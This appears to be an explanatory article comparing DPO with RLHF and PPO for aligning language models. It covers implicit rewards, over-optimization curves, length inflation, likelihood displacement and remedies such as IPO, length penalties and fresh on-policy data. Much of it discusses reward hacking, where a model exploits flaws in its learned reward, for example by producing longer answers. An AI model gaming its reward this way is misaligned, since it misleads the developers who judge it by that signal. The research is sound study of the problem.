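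The ideal figure comes from a formula for the optimal policy. If a share α of people prefer y_w to y_l, training should multiply the ratio of their probabilities by (α / (1 − α))^(1/β). With β = 0.1 and 70% agreement, that is a factor of almost 4,800, enough to reverse a reference model's 100-to-1 preference for the wrong response. Chen and colleagues found that in practice DPO rarely reverses the reference model's ranking, and they proved that even mild errors in that ranking can be very hard for DPO to correct.

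But this result doesn't show that the implicit reward is a poor scorer. In the RewardBench example above, the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly even though the policy gives the worse response about 3,000 times the probability of the better one. Chen and colleagues point out this difference, and argue that the policy's own ranking matters more in practice because users get samples from the policy. Their measure also penalizes preferred responses, which tend to be longer and so less probable. The problem isn't specific to DPO either, because Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, scored 40%, or 53% after the adjustment for length. The finding is strong evidence against the claim made at the poster that DPO is known to reach an optimal policy, if "optimal" refers to people's preferences, but it doesn't favor a separate reward model.

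### What would settle the question

The speakers' claim that nothing is lost was too strong. On the same data, at the sizes tested, a separate reward model usually generalizes a little better than the implicit reward. It may also gain more from the richer labels Sharma mentioned at the poster. A separate judge can also reason before scoring. On RewardBench 2's math questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model acting as a judge, scored 89.8, while Skywork's leading 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 77.6.

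A decisive experiment would train an implicit reward and a separate reward model from the same base models and preference pairs, at sizes well above seven billion parameters. It would test both on new subjects and, separately, on paraphrases of familiar responses. It would then use each reward to train the same starting policy with the same algorithm, and have people judge the results at several levels of KL divergence. If the gap is due to having too few parameters, it should shrink as the models grow. If DPO depends too much on particular words, the gap should be widest on the paraphrases, even for large models.

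## Does DPO over-optimize its reward?

At the 2023 oral, the speakers presented exact optimization as one of DPO's strengths. But every learned reward contains errors, and a policy that is optimal for that reward fully exploits them. On this view, PPO's imperfect optimization might protect a model from those errors.

The speakers' account changed within five months. At the poster in December 2023, Sharma said the group had seen no evidence of cases where PPO did better. In Latent Space's recording, he also said a well-tuned PPO pipeline usually works about as well as DPO. In April 2024, the speakers told the Stanford class that reward hacking is prominent in DPO, perhaps even more than in PPO. According to Recall, they blamed DPO's exact solution and suggested that a weaker optimizer such as PPO might be more stable. They had also heard that large DPO models could become wordy and go off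 track.

### How over-optimization looks in RLHF

The lecture started from a result about ordinary RLHF. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to measure how true quality changes as a policy optimizes a learned reward. Human labels cost too much, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's labels and optimized against the proxy with reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. They used the gold model to score the results at every stage.

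Their curve for the gold score has the form

R(d) = d · (a − b log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The constants a and b depend on the size of the reward model and of its training set. The score rises until log d = a/b − 1 and then falls. Under this formula, the gain falls to zero when the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The proxy's score can keep rising during the decline, so an engineer who watches only the proxy won't notice it.

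DPO has no separate proxy reward model, which makes over-optimization harder to define. In 2024, Rafailov and Finn worked on two papers about whether it occurs, first in response length and then in overall quality.

### Longer answers

People slightly preferred longer responses in the two datasets the DPO paper used. The preferred responses average 79.6 tokens in Anthropic's dialogue data and the rejected ones 75.7. For the Reddit summaries, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-2.8B on each dataset and found that DPO greatly amplified this difference. The models' answers were about twice as long on average as those in the data, and many were longer than almost all the responses people had compared. Smaller values of β, which let the policy move further from the reference model,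 produced longer answers.

In a dialogue run with β = 0.1, answers almost doubled in length within the first 10% of an epoch (one pass through the data). The win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, peaked at that point. Over the rest of the two epochs, only the length and the KL divergence kept growing. GPT-4 tends to favor long answers, so length may explain part of the early peak.

Park and colleagues then looked for the error in the implicit reward. The reward had little or no correlation with length on the responses in the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of the variation in reward on answers the DPO policy had written. Tests on held-out pairs from the same source would therefore have missed the problem. The same thing happens in RLHF when a policy starts producing answers on which its reward model is unreliable, except that in DPO the policy and the reward model are one network.

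Their remedy adds α times the length difference (winner minus loser) to the margin inside the DPO loss. With α = 0.01, a pair's starting weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.38 if the winner is 50 tokens longer, and rises to about 0.62 if the winner is 50 tokens shorter. The model therefore learns more from the pairs in which people chose the shorter answer. In the dialogue run, the regularized model improved steadily over both epochs. It finished with a higher win rate than standard DPO, with less than 40% of the KL divergence and answers almost half as long.

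### Quality that peaks early

Over-optimization turned out to affect more than length. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) published a broader test in June, a few weeks after the lecture, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, at seven values of β. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset, at the end of one epoch and at four earlier checkpoints.

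They also tried two relatives of DPO that replace the loss on the margin, where the margin m is β times the difference between the two log ratios:

| Method | Loss on the margin m | Effect on a pair that the model already ranks correctly |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) | Keeps pushing the responses apart, ever more weakly |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | Stops pushing once m reaches 1 |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | Pulls m back if it passes 1 |

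With all three, win rates rose as the policy moved away from the reference model, peaked and then fell. When the KL constraint was loose, the best model usually came only 25% of the way through the epoch. The formula from RLHF fitted these curves well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in d did about as well. The fit is good evidence of a pattern similar to the one in RLHF, but it doesn't establish that the cause is the same.

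Model size made a large difference. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference model and got worse almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model held up better. IPO was less prone to over-optimization than DPO and SLiC, and at the largest size it showed little or no decline. Smaller models and models under tighter KL constraints also relied more on response length. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with little capacity or a tight KL constraint learns the simplest feature that separates good responses from bad ones.

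The usual training statistics barely predicted over-optimization. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward had much relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak link between accuracy and win rate, but only because bigger models did better on both, and the link disappeared among models of the same size. The checkpoint with the lowest loss may well come after the win rate has peaked.

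These experiments show that DPO over-optimizes, but they don't support the lecture's suggestion that it does so more than PPO, because they include no PPO runs. The speakers' advice to compare whole curves applies here, since a weaker optimizer may look safer only because it has moved the policy less. A DPO user can get the same protection by raising β or stopping early. To show that DPO is worse, an experiment would have to find lower true quality than PPO at the same KL divergence. In the IMDb experiment, DPO did better than PPO on that measure.

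### Where the probability goes

One cause is the labels. If people prefer one response 99% of the time, the best margin is log 99, or about 4.6. With β = 0.1, the log ratios must then differ by about 46, so training should change the relative probability of the two responses by a factor of around 10^20. Most datasets contain only one label for each pair, which looks like a preference of 100%, so no finite gap minimizes the loss. Doubling the gap from 46 to 92 cuts the pair's loss from 0.01 to 0.0001, and widening it further would still reduce the loss slightly. The weight that the speakers praised at the oral slows the gap's growth but doesn't stop it.

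Training a separate reward model on the same labels pushes it to exaggerate margins in the same way, but RLHF then applies the KL penalty as a separate step, on responses the policy generates. DPO's β only sets how far apart the log ratios must be for a given margin, so if the margin has no limit, the log ratios can move apart without limit. This is the argument for IPO, which at β = 0.1 targets a gap of exactly 10.

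The other cause is that the loss contains only the difference between the log ratios, so the preferred response can become less likely without increasing the loss. With β = 0.1, the loss is 0.049 when the log ratios are +10 for the preferred response and −20 for the rejected one, and also when they are −10 and −40. But compared with the reference model, the preferred response is about 22,000 times more likely in the first case and about 22,000 times less likely in the second. Probabilities add up to one, so any probability that both responses lose goes to other responses, and the loss doesn't determine which ones.

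Rafailov and colleagues prove that with finite data the loss can have infinitely many minima that give weight to unseen responses. They also reproduced the effect without a language model, using a small decision tree with three choices at each step. They first trained a simple network to imitate one path, as engineers do before DPO, and then gave it a single preference for that path over another. With each of the three losses, both paths in the pair lost probability and some paths outside the data gained a good deal of it. IPO's fixed target therefore limits how far the two responses move apart but doesn't control where their probability goes. The Stanford speakers also warned that hinge and squared losses, which SLiC and IPO use, don't prevent reward hacking.

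### Is it bad for preferred responses to become less likely?

The fall is partly just arithmetic. If the preferred responses resemble samples from the reference model, which is usual when engineers have fine-tuned that model on them, then their average log ratio is approximately

average over y from π_ref of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

This quantity is zero before training, when the two models are identical, and negative afterward, because any change to the policy makes these responses less likely on average. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against it and found the familiar rise and fall. The models at first improved while their preferred responses became less likely, and got worse only when the probability fell too far.

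The average doesn't show which responses become more likely instead. Razin, in *Understanding and Overcoming Pitfalls in Language Model Alignment*, calls the effect likelihood displacement. It is benign if the probability moves to responses that mean much the same as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it moves to responses that mean the opposite. For example, if both responses in a pair refuse a dangerous request and people chose the politer one, training that makes both less likely could lead the model to give a different polite refusal or to comply. The loss on that pair would be equally low either way.

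Lambert shows the effect in a DPO run of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model, where the margin kept widening even as the preferred responses lost probability. A falling log probability is thus a reason to read the model's current outputs, but not to stop the run.

### The proposed remedies

One idea from the lecture and the discussion after it was to average the weights of several separately trained models, because their errors may partly cancel. The speakers thought this promising for both reward models and DPO policies, and said that practitioners had found large gains from merging models without knowing why it worked. Averaging adds no computation when the model is in use, because the result is a single network.

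Another was to train an ensemble of reward models, or a single reward model that outputs a distribution instead of one score. Disagreement within the ensemble would show which responses have uncertain rewards. Eisenstein and others had reported in 2023 that ensembles mitigate reward hacking in RLHF but do not eliminate it. The idea is also more awkward for DPO, because every member of the ensemble is a full language model.

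The discussion also returned to methods that optimize win rate directly, since engineers train models for reward but usually judge them by how often they win. According to Recall, the speakers said that these methods may do better in experiments, but that any advantage over DPO depends on the context. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, raising a response's reward also raises its chance of winning, so the two aims largely coincide.

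Researchers have tested length penalties more thoroughly, with mixed results. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that a version of DPO that reduces the influence of length on the likelihood performed better, with outputs 10–40% shorter. But when Rafailov and colleagues applied Park's penalty to the Reddit summaries, the 2.8-billion-parameter model still over-optimized, possibly more than before. The penalty raised length-adjusted win rates, except when the policy had to stay close to the reference model, in which case it lowered them. These results don't conflict with Park's steady improvement, which came from a single dialogue run at one value of β.

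The remaining idea was to collect new preferences on the model's latest responses. This addresses the cause most directly, because it provides labels for responses where the implicit reward is wrong. Sharma, Rafailov and Finn co-wrote a paper with Tajwar and others, posted the same month as the lecture, whose title recommends that preference fine-tuning "should leverage suboptimal, on-policy data", meaning data from the model being trained. Two rounds of newly labeled responses improved the DPO model that Lin and colleagues tested.

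### The case for reinforcement learning on fresh samples

Supporters of PPO and similar methods argue that a model should learn from what it currently writes. If probability drifts toward a strange response, the policy will soon produce that response and receive a score for it. DPO can't correct the drift this way because it draws no samples. Lambert adds that the data and β fix in advance how far DPO should move the policy, while some reinforcement learning runs adjust the strength of the penalty during training. He thinks methods like DPO have a slightly lower performance ceiling because they depend on what the dataset covers.

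Fresh samples aren't enough, though. Gao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train policies on their own samples, and the policies still over-optimized because the proxy had received no new information from the gold model. The stronger version of RLHF also needs fresh judgments. Liu's *Appendix A. Guest Lecture*, a set of notes on a class by Sharma, describes it as a loop that repeatedly samples the current policy, labels its new failures and retrains. A group can also run DPO in such a loop, so much of the difference between the methods comes from the data they use.

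Reinforcement learning also has a weakness that DPO avoids. Razin and his co-authors proved that it makes slow progress when the reward model gives similar scores to all the responses the policy is likely to generate, however accurately it ranks them. In their experiments with Pythia-2.8B, a perfectly accurate reward model could therefore do worse than a less accurate one. Progress slows on any reward, including the true one, so a poor optimizer may limit real improvement as much as exploitation. This weakens the argument that a poor optimizer is a useful safeguard.

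Reinforcement learning has no large lead over DPO in direct comparisons on preference data. Most of the PPO runs by Malik and colleagues, for example, only matched DPO. The case for reinforcement learning is clearer when a program can check the answer, as in math and coding, because the result of the check can serve as the reward and there is no learned proxy to exploit. In slides from 2026, Sharma recommends such verifiable rewards as a response to reward hacking and credits them with leading to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Sharma adds that "not everything can be made verifiable". Tone, judgment and open-ended writing still require something like preference data.

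### DPO as one stage of training

Developers now often use DPO between fine-tuning on demonstrations and a final round of reinforcement learning, or as a cheap substitute for the latter. Lambert lists several open models from the second half of 2025:

| Model | Use of DPO |
|---|---|
| SmolLM 3 (July) | On reasoning traces, after fine-tuning on demonstrations |
| Olmo 3 (November) | The same |
| LFM2 (November) | A length-normalized version on partly fresh data, before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |
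| Nemotron 3 (December) | Combined with a related loss, on data scored by a reward model |

Olmo 3 also complicates the case for fresh data. Its developers, Lambert among them, drew on a finding that the gap in quality between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them. A large model can write the preferred response and a very small one the rejected response, so the model in training doesn't need to write either. Lambert thinks DPO works especially well in pipelines that, like this one, combine data from many teacher models. Overall, he considers DPO a path to a solid model, "but not to the best model", and thinks most large laboratories have the engineers to run methods with higher peak performance. He also considers the choice of algorithm far less important than the base model and the data.

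At the industry event in June 2024, Rafailov and Sharma recommended trying DPO first. Rafailov's paper from the same month showed quality falling within a single epoch. The recommendation is compatible with this finding if users test checkpoints on real outputs and stop training early. Rafailov and his co-authors call for studies of larger models, which they couldn't afford to run.

Sharma's later teaching is more restrained than the 2023 talks. Sharma (2025), in *RL for LLMs*, still told students that open-source models "now almost all just use DPO", and credited it with improving closed models too. The heading on the corresponding 2026 slide mentions only open-source models. In both lectures, Sharma describes DPO as simple and effective, with properties similar to those of RLHF, but lists as a drawback that it "does not leverage online data".
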